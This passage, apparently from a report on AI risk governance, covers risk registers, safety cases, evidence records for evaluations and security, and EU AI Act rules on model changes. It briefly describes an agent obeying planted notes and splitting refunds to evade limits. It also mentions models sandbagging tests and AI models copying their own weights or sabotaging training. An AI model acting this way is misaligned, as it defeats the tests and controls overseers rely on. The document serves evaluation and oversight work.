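Here F is the agent's failure, H is the resulting harm and S is its size. This formula multiplies actual probabilities and amounts, unlike the risk score. In another invented comparison, the agent fails in 4% of sessions with or without an independent check. Without the check, 80% of those failures cause harm averaging 60 units of money, so the average loss is 1.92 units per session. With the check, 1% of failures cause harm averaging 70 units, and the average loss falls to 0.028 units per session.

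Different people usually measure the two probabilities. An evaluation team can plant notes and count how often the agent obeys them. Security specialists can find out whether an attacker could get around the authorisation service, steal its credentials or change the refund limit. The register entry needs a claim and an evidence record for each probability, because a good result from one team can't make up for a missing result from the other.

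A failure in either the evaluation evidence or the security evidence should reopen the entry. Suppose a penetration test finds that any support employee can raise the refund limit to €50,000. The evaluation results are unchanged and the 60 forced attempts are still accurate, but those attempts tested a limit that an attacker could raise. Or suppose a new evaluation finds that the agent splits a large refund into small ones over several days. The authorisation service would approve each one, as designed, and the security team's report would still show a pass.

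A system can sometimes stay in use after its entry is reopened. In the refund example, the claim about planted notes remains refuted during the pilot. Srivastava's rules forbid full deployment in that situation but allow restricted use. For high-consequence risks, restricted use requires a tested control outside the model that prevents the harm. The approver has to decide again whether to allow restricted use when the result for either security or the model's behaviour changes. The entry should show the two results separately so that a green mark for security doesn't hide a red one for the model's behaviour.

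### Registers and safety cases

A register assesses risks one at a time, so it can't show that the system as a whole is safe enough. If a company accepts twenty risks, each with at most a 1% chance of serious harm in a year, the combined chance could be as high as 20%, even though every row would look acceptable. The register also can't show that it includes every risk.

A safety case is meant to make the overall argument that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides it into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that a 30-day pilot is acceptably safe. The argument would have to show that the listed ways of losing money or exposing data are the important ones, that the tests on each are sufficient, and that the safeguards won't all fail together.

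A register tends to leave out that reasoning, and a safety case can get it wrong. People who write safety cases usually want the system approved, and they may build a persuasive argument on an assumption that nobody tested. A reader who checks every test report could still miss that assumption. If it is false, much of the argument that depends on it also fails.

The method comes from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers work from precise specifications and designs stay fairly stable between certifications. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives several reasons why it suits AI less well. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, so an argument that covered every known danger may be incomplete a month later. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so developers tend to show instead that a system is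 no worse than the people or software it replaces, even if nobody ever certified those. A supplier may also update the model in ways the system owner can't control. The paper proposes reusable templates and links from claims to live measurements, which should make the argument easier to update.

A supplier's update is a problem for a register too, but reopening three rows is much less work than rewriting the argument in a safety case. The register and the safety case can share the same claims and evidence records. For the gym chatbot, a register with a page explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable together would probably be enough. The developer of a model with systemic risk needs something closer to a full safety case, and the justification in its Model Report already serves much the same purpose.

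### Who owns a risk and who approves it

NIST makes the risk owner accountable for keeping a risk within the organisation's requirements, though a separate risk manager may handle the chosen response day to day. The owner needs the authority to act on the risk. A security analyst who could neither lower the limit nor delay the launch, for example, would be accountable for the refund risk without being able to control it. NIST also treats the knowledge, training and experience of the people responsible as a significant risk factor in how well controls work.

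The EU Code has more detailed rules for signatories whose models have systemic risk. Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides the work into four responsibilities. The Code presumes that a company complies if it assigns them roughly as follows, though the company may show compliance in another way.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent body | Oversees how the company manages systemic risk |
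| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Conducts risk assessments and monitors the process |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Reports to the board on whether the process is adequate |

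The head of research or product owns the risk because that person can change the work that creates it. But the same person may be under pressure to release the model, and has a reason to judge the risk small. The Code therefore assigns monitoring to an executive who must not be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight mainly to one board member.

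This separates monitoring from ownership, but Measure 8.1 doesn't specify who must approve an individual risk. Its wording seems to allow a head of product to own a risk and also make the final decision to accept it, even if a chief risk officer without a veto objects. Srivastava is stricter about high-consequence risks, which neither the business owner nor the person responsible for the evaluation can approve. The evidence can't come only from the team that built or runs the system. In the refund example, the builders ran the first 25 trials, and a reviewer with a separate reporting line ran the later 60.

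An independent reviewer is less likely to reach a convenient result but can still run a bad test. Srivastava hypothesizes that independent challenges find failures that self-assessments miss, but lists this as untested. It seems likely, though nobody knows how large the difference is for AI systems or whether it justifies the cost for a low-risk product.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification about these roles is greatest there, and it provides a detailed checklist. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people in these roles adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, an owner whose claim is Unresolved after 25 trials may be unable to run the next 60.

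Very small companies can't fill four separate roles. If the gym chatbot firm has five employees, its founder may well own every risk and approve every launch. The firm could ask an outside nutritionist to judge the test answers and ask the gym chain to approve the remaining risk to its members. If the chain refused, the firm would know that its customer doesn't consider the evidence good enough.

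## What makes evaluation and security results usable as evidence

A customer can believe a test result and still reject it as evidence. If a supplier reports that its software agrees with recruiters on 91% of job applications, a warehouse operator can't rely on that score without knowing which version the supplier tested, on how many applications, and what counted as agreement. For a clean penetration test, the operator needs to know what the testers attacked, how long they spent, and what has changed in the system since.

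### What has to accompany a score

The ranking software did less well on applications by people writing in a second language, agreeing with recruiters on 78% of them. The table shows what an evidence record for that score should contain. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Ranking software 3.2, with a dated version of the language model | The supplier may have replaced the model since |
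| Prompts | The full ranking prompt and the job description | Different wording can change the ranking |
| Tools | CV reader on, web search off | With search on, the model could look applicants up |
| Computing budget | One attempt per application, with a fixed limit on output | More attempts could produce a score that customers never see |
| Safeguards | Filter for hidden instructions on, recruiter review off | Otherwise nobody can tell whether the software or a recruiter caught the errors |
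| Sample size | 39 of 50 applications | Seven out of nine also rounds to 78% |
| Scoring method | Two recruiters placed each application in the top, middle or bottom third without seeing the software's rank | A looser definition of agreement would give a higher score |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 65% to 87% | A buyer might otherwise treat 78% as exact |
| Elicitation | Testers tried four prompts on separate applications and kept the best | A low score may only mean that the testers made little effort |

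The number of attempts allowed can by itself change a score substantially. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, it has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts (1 − 0.8^12). OpenAI allowed twelve attempts in some cybersecurity tests of GPT-5, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. The 93% is more informative about misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. For a warehouse buying software that ranks each applicant once, the 20% success rate on a single attempt is more relevant.

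Elicitation matters most when a low score would suggest that a model is safe. A model might fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because the testers wrote a poor prompt, because a software bug cut the run short, or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques against these problems. Testers must match the skills of people who might misuse the model and give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also calls for companies to fund engineers to check the results for bugs and refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is.

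Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about this work. The Future of Life Institute compared eight of them, using models from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their techniques, such as repeated attempts and extra tools, though OpenAI didn't always specify which technique it had used in which test. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mentioned none. They may have done the work without reporting it, but a reader who sees a low score from them can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed to bring it out.

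Whether safeguards should be on during a test depends on what the test is meant to show. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of whether models could run a political influence campaign without human help. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half with the safeguards off. The first result shows how the product behaves, and the second shows what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed. A record containing only one of these results could lead a reader to underestimate or overestimate the risk.

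Two tests on the same subject can also measure different things. Anthropic gave its models 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and judged 99.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses appropriate. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found only 64% of the same model's English answers to voters' questions accurate and complete. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic checked whether the model refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, while the institute compared each answer with official election rules.

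The institute's overall result depends on the scoring too. Across six models, 29% of the English answers fell short. More than half of those had the main facts right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. If only outdated or wrong answers are counted, the figure is 12%.

### Validity and reproducibility in the EU Code

The European Commission's Code requires evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour" and divides this into three qualities.

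- Internal validity. The results are as accurate as science allows within the test itself, with no flaws of method that could undermine them. A developer can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, judges who don't know which result the developer wants, and precautions that keep the test questions out of the training data.
- External validity. The results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is.
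- Reproducibility. Other people can get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. An independent group might repeat the test, or the developer might securely give the AI Office what it would need to do so.

A test can have one of these qualities and lack another. When teenagers joined the gym, for example, the chatbot's 400 test conversations lost external validity for the new members but may have kept the other two qualities.

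The Code is fairly lenient about external validity. A developer can satisfy the example it gives by carefully documenting the difference between its test and real use, even if that difference is large. Documentation doesn't reduce the difference, so readers still have to decide whether it matters for their own use.

Reproducibility and external validity can also conflict. Tests are easier to repeat through a developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model, because researchers can fix more of the settings. The Code accordingly lists publicly available interfaces of this kind among the ways to show reproducibility. But most people use the chatbot's website or app, where the provider adds its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, warns that unannounced updates can affect a named model on either route.

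The full standard applies only to full risk assessments, which signatories must carry out before release. Between these assessments, they run lighter checks, often automated, that don't have to meet the standard. If a company says it "evaluated" its model in March, it could mean either.

### Which chatbot the testers used

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wanted its election test to approximate what a typical voter would see, but it used the actual chatbot for only one of the six models. De la Fuente and colleagues queried the other five through a developer interface, which they acknowledge may lack the consumer products' instructions, filters and election safeguards. They had to type the questions for the sixth, Meta's, into the chatbot by hand, so they warn against comparing its results directly with the others. They asked each question only once, so chance could have made any answer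 better or worse than the model's usual one.

A provider could reasonably object that such a test leaves out its safeguards. In April, Anthropic described two protections on Claude.ai, its consumer website. Every conversation includes instructions on political neutrality, and a banner directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. Someone using the developer interface wouldn't see the banner and might not get the instructions. But neither protection corrects an answer that gives the wrong registration deadline. The banner should count if the testers are judging everything a voter would see on the screen, but not if they are judging only the text.

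Testers could check such an objection by entering some of the same questions on the website on the same days. If the error rates were similar, the missing safeguards would probably not explain the mistakes.

De la Fuente and colleagues explain the problem in the limitations section of the institute's report, but the summary refers to "default consumer models", so someone who read only the summary would probably assume that the researchers had used the ordinary apps.

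In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much benchmark results depend on whether a model is tested through the developer interface or the chatbot's website. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. They submitted matching requests within seconds of each other, started a new chat for every question and ran everything five times. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface, and repeated runs agreed more often there. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

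Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the developer interface. They added publicly circulated copies of the providers' hidden instructions and varied the settings for randomness and reasoning. This changed some of the scores but didn't reliably close the gap. Some of the gap may come from differences between model versions. Providers don't generally disclose which exact version a chatbot uses, so the researchers could only match each chatbot with the closest documented version.

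On average, then, models looked better through the developer interface, so the institute's scores may overstate how well the chatbots that voters use perform. But this is only weak evidence about the election test, because the institute left web search on, while Wang and colleagues switched it off for ChatGPT and Claude. Models need to search for information like current voting rules.

The right interface to test depends on the claim. Evidence of what voters see has to come from the website. The ranking company's software reaches its language model through the developer interface, so results from that interface are closer to the company's own use than results from a chatbot app. The company would still have to test the model with its own prompt and filters.

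### What published results leave out

De la Fuente and colleagues at least disclosed which interfaces they used, but most published scores come with much less information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects public test results and flags missing information. The researchers drew on 52 papers to list what should accompany an evaluation, and refined the tool through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The tool combines existing descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and basic facts about models, and covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

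The tool gives every score a full path that shows what was measured and who reported it. For example, it records the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH as an accuracy score on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of that benchmark, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Readers can then see when two scores with the same label come from different questions or scoring rules.

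Each result then gets four signals:

- Reproducibility flags missing settings that someone would need to rerun the test. The minimum is the temperature, which controls randomness, and the maximum length of the output. Tests of AI agents also need the surrounding software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
- Completeness measures how much of a 28-field description is available for the benchmark.
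- Provenance shows whether the model's developer or someone else reported the score, along with known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability flags scores that differ by more than a 5% threshold between test setups or between reporters.

Researchers can see exactly which settings are missing. Other readers get a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. The tool gives no grades, because its designers wanted to expose reporting choices without enforcing a standard.

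Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum settings. All the tests of AI agents lacked both the plan and the limits. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had published results. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

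The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or about three of 28 fields. This figure probably understates how well benchmarks are documented, because the tool takes much of its information from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median therefore partly reflects how many benchmarks have cards, and some of the missing information may be in papers that nobody has yet turned into a card.

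Outside checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their results differed by more than the threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may mean little, especially on short tests. Still, a buyer who has seen only one published score should probably not assume a second tester would get the same one. Scores that came only from the developer were more common on benchmarks for AI agents (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

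A benchmark's record could have all 28 fields filled in even if the benchmark contains the wrong questions. The findings are also about public reporting, and a developer may have the missing settings in its own files. A customer that has signed a confidentiality agreement can therefore use the list of missing fields to decide what to ask the developer.

### Security records and how they go stale

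Security evidence, unlike most test scores, also depends on what attackers know, so it can become outdated even if the system and its users don't change. The table covers the records that customers and regulators are most likely to see.

| Record | Risk it bears on | What a pass means | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | The system contains a flawed component that nobody knows about | The company knew what the system contained on that date | Someone adds, replaces or updates a component |
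| Signed model file | Someone swaps or alters the model | The file is the one that the key's owner signed | The company retrains or converts the model, or someone steals the key |
| Access records | Staff misuse their access, or an outsider uses a stolen account | Everyone with access on the review date had a reason for it | People join, leave or change jobs |
| Penetration test | An outsider breaks in through a technical weakness | The testers found no serious way in, within their time and scope | New software, newly exposed services or new methods of attack |
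| Red-team report | A determined opponent achieves a particular goal | The team failed, or staff stopped it in time | Changes to the model, the defences or the staff, or better methods |
| Vulnerability records | A known flaw stays open | No known serious flaw was open on that date | The discovery of another flaw |
| Weight protection records | Someone steals the model | The listed controls worked against the attackers the company had in mind | New copies, new routes of access or a model more worth stealing |

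A component inventory, also called an AI bill of materials, lists the parts of a system with their versions and suppliers. For the ranking software, it would include the language model, any data used to train it further, the code that extracts text from CVs and the service that hosts everything. If someone announces a flaw in the text-extraction code, the company can look up whether it uses the affected version. A complete inventory is not evidence of quality, since every component on it could be faulty. The entry for a hosted model may be vague, because the company knows only the supplier's name for it.

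A digital signature adds an identity to the hashes that protect stored records. The publisher of a model signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the owner of the key signed it. The publisher may still have signed a biased model or one trained on tampered data. The company should check the signature whenever it loads the model, because a check at download can't detect a later swap. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware creates a new file that the publisher's signature doesn't cover, and test results for the original may not apply to it.

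Access records include permission lists, which show who may use something, and logs, which show who did. Logs are needed to find out that an authorised employee copied a file on her last day, and permission lists to find out how many other people could have done so. For models with systemic risk that haven't been released for download, the European Commission's Code lists a check, at least every six months, of which people and software can access the model's weights (the parameters set during training). If a company relied on that check alone, someone who left the day after a check could keep access for half a year. Removing access on the day someone leaves is safer, and the six-monthly check can then be used to find mistakes.

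Penetration tests and red-team exercises overlap, but a penetration test usually looks for as many weaknesses as possible within an agreed scope, while a red team pursues a specific goal, such as reaching the applicants' data without the security staff noticing. In AI, "red-teaming" can also mean trying to make a model misbehave. The Code uses the term in both senses, for model evaluations and for tests of network and building security. A supplier that has "red-teamed" its ranking software may have spent a month trying to provoke biased rankings and never examined who can get into the database. Buyers should ask which kind of test was done and how hard the testers tried, which matters as much here as it does for a capability test.

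An empty vulnerability record may mean that the system is sound or that nobody has looked for flaws. It is better evidence that the system is sound if the company also gives people a way to report flaws and can show how quickly it fixed earlier ones. A record of twelve flaws, all fixed within a week, would reassure most buyers more than an empty one. The Code includes secure channels for outside reports, regular software updates and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws).

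The model developer is responsible for protecting the weights, and the gym chatbot firm has none to protect if it uses a hosted model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer couldn't take it back. The Code's measures include a register of every device that holds a copy, strong encryption, restricted entry to data centres and limits on how fast data can leave through the interfaces that reach the weights. A developer doesn't have to take these measures if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The release of a strong open model could therefore end the duty for the developer of a weaker closed one, even if that developer has changed nothing.

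### The Security Goal and independent reviews

Passing a security test means little unless readers know which attackers it covered, since defences that stop a curious employee may not stop a professional criminal. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to set a Security Goal specifying which attackers their defences should keep out. The goal must cover at least non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects.

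The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have extensive infrastructure for attacks but no access to the target. Ten people working for three months would put in about 600 person-days, compared with ten for a week-long penetration test by two people. The testers may have advantages, such as inside information about the system, but a clean report from them is weak evidence that the company has met the goal.

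The minimum list doesn't name states. A developer would have to include a foreign intelligence service among the other expected attackers only if it expects one to try to steal its model. Two companies could therefore comply with very different goals, as with the Code's criteria for acceptable risk. The Model Report also has to explain how far the defences align with relevant standards or guidance, such as the research organisation RAND's report on securing model weights, which gives the AI Office another point of comparison.

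The Code requires an outside reviewer to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and to be free to reach its own conclusions. A security firm that earned half of its income from one developer would struggle to qualify as that developer's reviewer. The Code is less strict about when a company needs such a reviewer. It calls for regular outside security reviews to validate the defences "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large developer could decide that its own experts are good enough. Model evaluations, by contrast, require outside evaluators unless an exception applies.

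Relying on internal experts seems wrong for insider threats. They may know the systems best, but they are also among the people who could abuse them, and they may not want to report that a colleague's design has failed. The Code offers other checks, including frequent red-teaming, tests of staff integrity and a security team that watches for suspicious activity. The developer can organise all of these itself, so an outside review is still the most useful check for a regulator who has to rely on the report.

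### Why safety results need security evidence

A safety test is relevant to the warehouse operator only if the tested model is the one now ranking its applicants, which the test alone can't establish. Suppose the ranking company runs a downloadable model on its own servers and tests it in January. In March, an engineer replaces the file with a compressed version to save money but keeps the old name. The January report is still accurate for the original model and the logs still show the same model name, but the 78% figure may no longer apply.

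To show that the test results apply to the deployed system, the company has to record the hash of the model it tested and compare it with the hash of the model file each time a server loads that file. It has to do the same for the prompt, filter settings and list of tools, because the test covered all of them together. It also needs access records showing who could have changed any of these, or the log of hashes, between checks.

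Customers of a hosted model can't make this comparison, because they never receive the file. They depend on the supplier's version name and whatever security evidence supports it. Some processors can produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, which is called attestation. The Code mentions such hardware as a way to protect weights from theft, and a supplier could in principle also use it to show customers which model is running. Without attestation, the ranking company can send the same test applications to the model every week. A marked difference in the answers would suggest that something had changed, but similar answers wouldn't rule out a change.

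Security also depends on evaluations. Under the European Commission's Code, the Security Goal must reflect the model's current capabilities and those the developer expects it to gain. It must also cover insiders, including AI models that might copy their own weights or sabotage training. If testers make little effort and underestimate a model's hacking ability, the company may run it in a sandbox too weak to contain it.

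Good evaluations can create a security problem. To find out what a model can do, testers may need the version with the fewest safeguards, and sometimes access to its internal workings. The Code requires developers to consider the risk of giving testers this access and to protect the tests accordingly. The test version would probably be more useful to a thief than the public one, so the access records should also cover its copies and users.

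## Changes to the model or system that call for reassessment

A company can tell that a deployed file has changed if its hash no longer matches the one recorded at testing, but the mismatch does not show whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt causes a mismatch, and so does switching to a new language model. Companies cannot repeat every test after every edit, so they need a rule for deciding which changes call for reassessment. EU law, Californian law and the leading developers' own policies each contain such a rule, and the rules differ considerably.

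### How technical changes alter risk

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sorts changes by whether they happen in the model, the system around it, the safeguards, or the organisation that runs it. The table lists common changes in the first three, with invented examples.

| Change | How it can alter risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | Errors move from one group of people to another, even if the average stays the same | The ranking software learns from a year in which few older people applied |
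| Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task | The model loses habits it learned earlier, including refusals | The gym chatbot learns a friendlier tone and starts agreeing with members who want to skip meals |
| Swapped base model | Almost any behaviour can change, including behaviour nobody thought to test | A new model ranks applicants more accurately but obeys instructions hidden in CVs |
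| New tools or permissions | A wrong answer becomes a wrong action | The support agent could only recommend refunds and can now issue them |
| More computing at run time | The model succeeds at tasks it used to fail, including harmful ones | The model gets twelve attempts at a problem instead of one |
| Altered prompt | A new instruction interferes with an old one | Told to be brief, the chatbot stops advising members to see a doctor |
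| Weakened safeguard | Errors that a filter used to stop now reach people | The firm loosens the filter after members complain about blocked questions |

An organisation can also raise the risk without changing the software. If recruiters stop reading the applications that the software ranks lowest, mistakes they used to catch will go through. Comparing hashes would not reveal this change, but CERRE counts such changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risk.

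Extra computing at run time is similarly easy to miss. The model's weights stay the same, so checking the model file won't reveal the change, but the model can now do more than old test results show.

Fine-tuning can have unintended effects because it adjusts the same parameters that store everything else the model has learned. Even a few hundred harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. The firm would probably test whether the chatbot had become friendlier, since that was the aim, but might not repeat the tests on dangerous diets.

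The amount of engineering a change requires is a poor guide to how much it affects risk. A new permission that takes a minute to grant can matter more than weeks of retraining. It is also hard to predict whether a change will raise or lower risk. In Gringras's experiments, the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less so.

### The EU test for substantial modification

For high-risk systems, the test under the AI Act is whether a change is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines the term, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* page reproduces the wording. A company can apply the definition as a series of questions.

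1. Is the high-risk system already on the market or in service? Until then, changes are part of development.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it isn't a substantial modification.
3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data, human oversight and documentation?
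4. Does the change modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

An unplanned change meets the definition if the answer to either question 3 or question 4 is "yes." The law then treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment, and a customer or other outsider who made the change becomes its provider. New purposes raise separate problems, so the discussion below covers only changes that affect compliance.

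The wording of that part of the definition is not fully settled. Article 3(23) requires that compliance be "affected". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the rule, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. A recital can't override an article, but the difference matters in practice because a company that has just replaced its operating system can say at once that compliance may be affected, but has to run tests to find out whether it is.

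It is also unclear whether an improvement counts as a substantial modification. An update that makes the ranking software more accurate for every group affects compliance in the sense that the software now meets the accuracy requirement more comfortably. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, this update would probably not be substantial, because a modification is substantial only if the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. CERRE notes that the AI Act's concept comes from the same tradition, which is a good reason to read it the same way. But the Act's definition doesn't mention increased risk, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on that reading.

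### Three changes to a hiring tool

CERRE describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then changes the details of the example. Three of the variations concern the compliance part of the test, and CERRE leaves all three largely unresolved.

In one example, the retailer's HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned this retraining, assessed it and set limits on the results, a retrained model within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the vendor did not plan for it, whether the modification is substantial depends on how much accuracy has shifted and for whom. To find out whether it needs a reassessment, the retailer has to measure accuracy for each group, which is already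 part of an assessment.

The Act has a separate exception for systems that keep learning in use, but Recital 128 describes these as "automatically adapting", so the exception may not cover a model that somebody retrains once a year. This shouldn't matter much, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

In another variant, the HR department uses the vendor's controls to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and the training data stay the same. But if the department gives more weight to unbroken employment, parents who took several years off work will drop down the list, and software that passed its bias tests might now fail those tests, which would affect compliance.

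Even if the vendor foresaw that customers would move the controls it built, it may not have assessed the settings they choose. With ten weights and five positions for each, there are 9,765,625 combinations (5^10), and no vendor will test them all. A more realistic plan is to limit how far each weight can move and test the extremes. If someone in the retailer's HR department moves a slider beyond what the vendor assessed, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to write a technical file. CERRE points out that vendors have a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment costs them more but leaves their customers with less to reassess.

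In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. This is the strongest case for a substantial modification. A line in the technical file such as "we may upgrade the model from time to time" probably isn't enough to avoid this, because it anticipates the swap but doesn't describe its effect on applicants. The vendor is already the provider and remains responsible, but it probably needs a new conformity assessment unless it had planned the swap in detail. Recruitment vendors don't have to wait for a notified body. Vendors could face this situation often, since developers may give only 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

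### Where the test is hardest to apply

The definition compares one system before and after a change, which works badly when systems depend on each other. CERRE imagines a hospital with AI systems from several vendors. One estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients under a pre-approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Its scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward system may receive scores outside the range its vendor validated it for. The ward system may therefore miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it and neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

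A long run of small updates causes a similar problem, since each may be too minor to count even though together they produce a different system. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check of whether such updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it also warns about the extra work. It wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. That suits the technology companies that support its work, but the concern is reasonable, because a rule that makes every fix expensive will leave some faults unfixed.

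A vendor may run a live experiment, sending a small share of real applications to a new version to compare it with the old one. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market but not testing in real-world conditions, and CERRE says such an experiment could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the vendor might need a new conformity assessment before it can find out whether the new version works well.

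The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification. Its *Article 96* page shows that this duty survived the July 2026 amendments. The amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law, but none for those on substantial modification, which CERRE still described as forthcoming in June. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems from May cover only which systems are high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the definition of substantial modification vague and says it creates uncertainty for organisations.

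The closest substitute comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products and has a definition of substantial modification with the same structure. In July, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance that explains this definition and other topics, with 67 practical examples in total. Under an earlier draft, as CERRE describes it, the test is whether an update creates new ways to attack the product or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. A provider of ranking software could similarly check whether an update creates new ways to treat applicants unfairly. It couldn't rely on the guidance's conclusions about particular updates, because a security update that is routine under the Cyber Resilience Act may still change the rankings.

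### Modifying someone else's general-purpose model

A company that fine-tunes another developer's general-purpose model needs to know whether it has created a new model and become its provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't address this, so the Commission tried to do so in guidelines published in July 2025.

Under those guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains, the Commission assumes a significant change when the training compute for the modification exceeds a third of what the original model took:

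C(modification) > C(original) / 3

For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model was trained with and can't estimate it. In that case, they use a third of 10^25 if the model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. Suppose the gym chatbot firm trains a model with 100 billion parameters on its library of articles, which contains about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so this takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. The firm could repeat this training half a million times before reaching the threshold for a model with systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports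 that few modifications should qualify for now, although the Commission expects more to qualify in future. A modifier that does qualify has to document only its modification.

The obvious objection is that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Someone can remove a model's refusals with far less than a third of its training compute, and connecting the model to a bank account requires no training. A company could also use a lot of compute to teach a model Estonian without making it more dangerous.

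The rule also becomes more lenient as models get larger. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25. A modifier could therefore add three times the amount of training at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model and still fall below the threshold.

One advantage of compute is that a company can estimate it before training starts and so know its duties in advance, whereas it can't measure a change in capabilities until the new model exists. But the one-third rule is only an indicator of a significant change, so deliberately removing safety training might still count as significant even below the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had similar doubts about the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. In a statement published with the Code, they asked the European Commission to explore thresholds based on other factors,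 including capabilities.

### When a developer must update its Model Report

The one-third rule applies only to outsiders. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), treat everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run starts as further development of the same model. A developer therefore doesn't create a new model, however much it retrains the existing one. Developers that have signed the Code must keep checking whether their last Model Report still holds.

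Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The measure gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer itself named in the report, as ones that would end the justification, has occurred.
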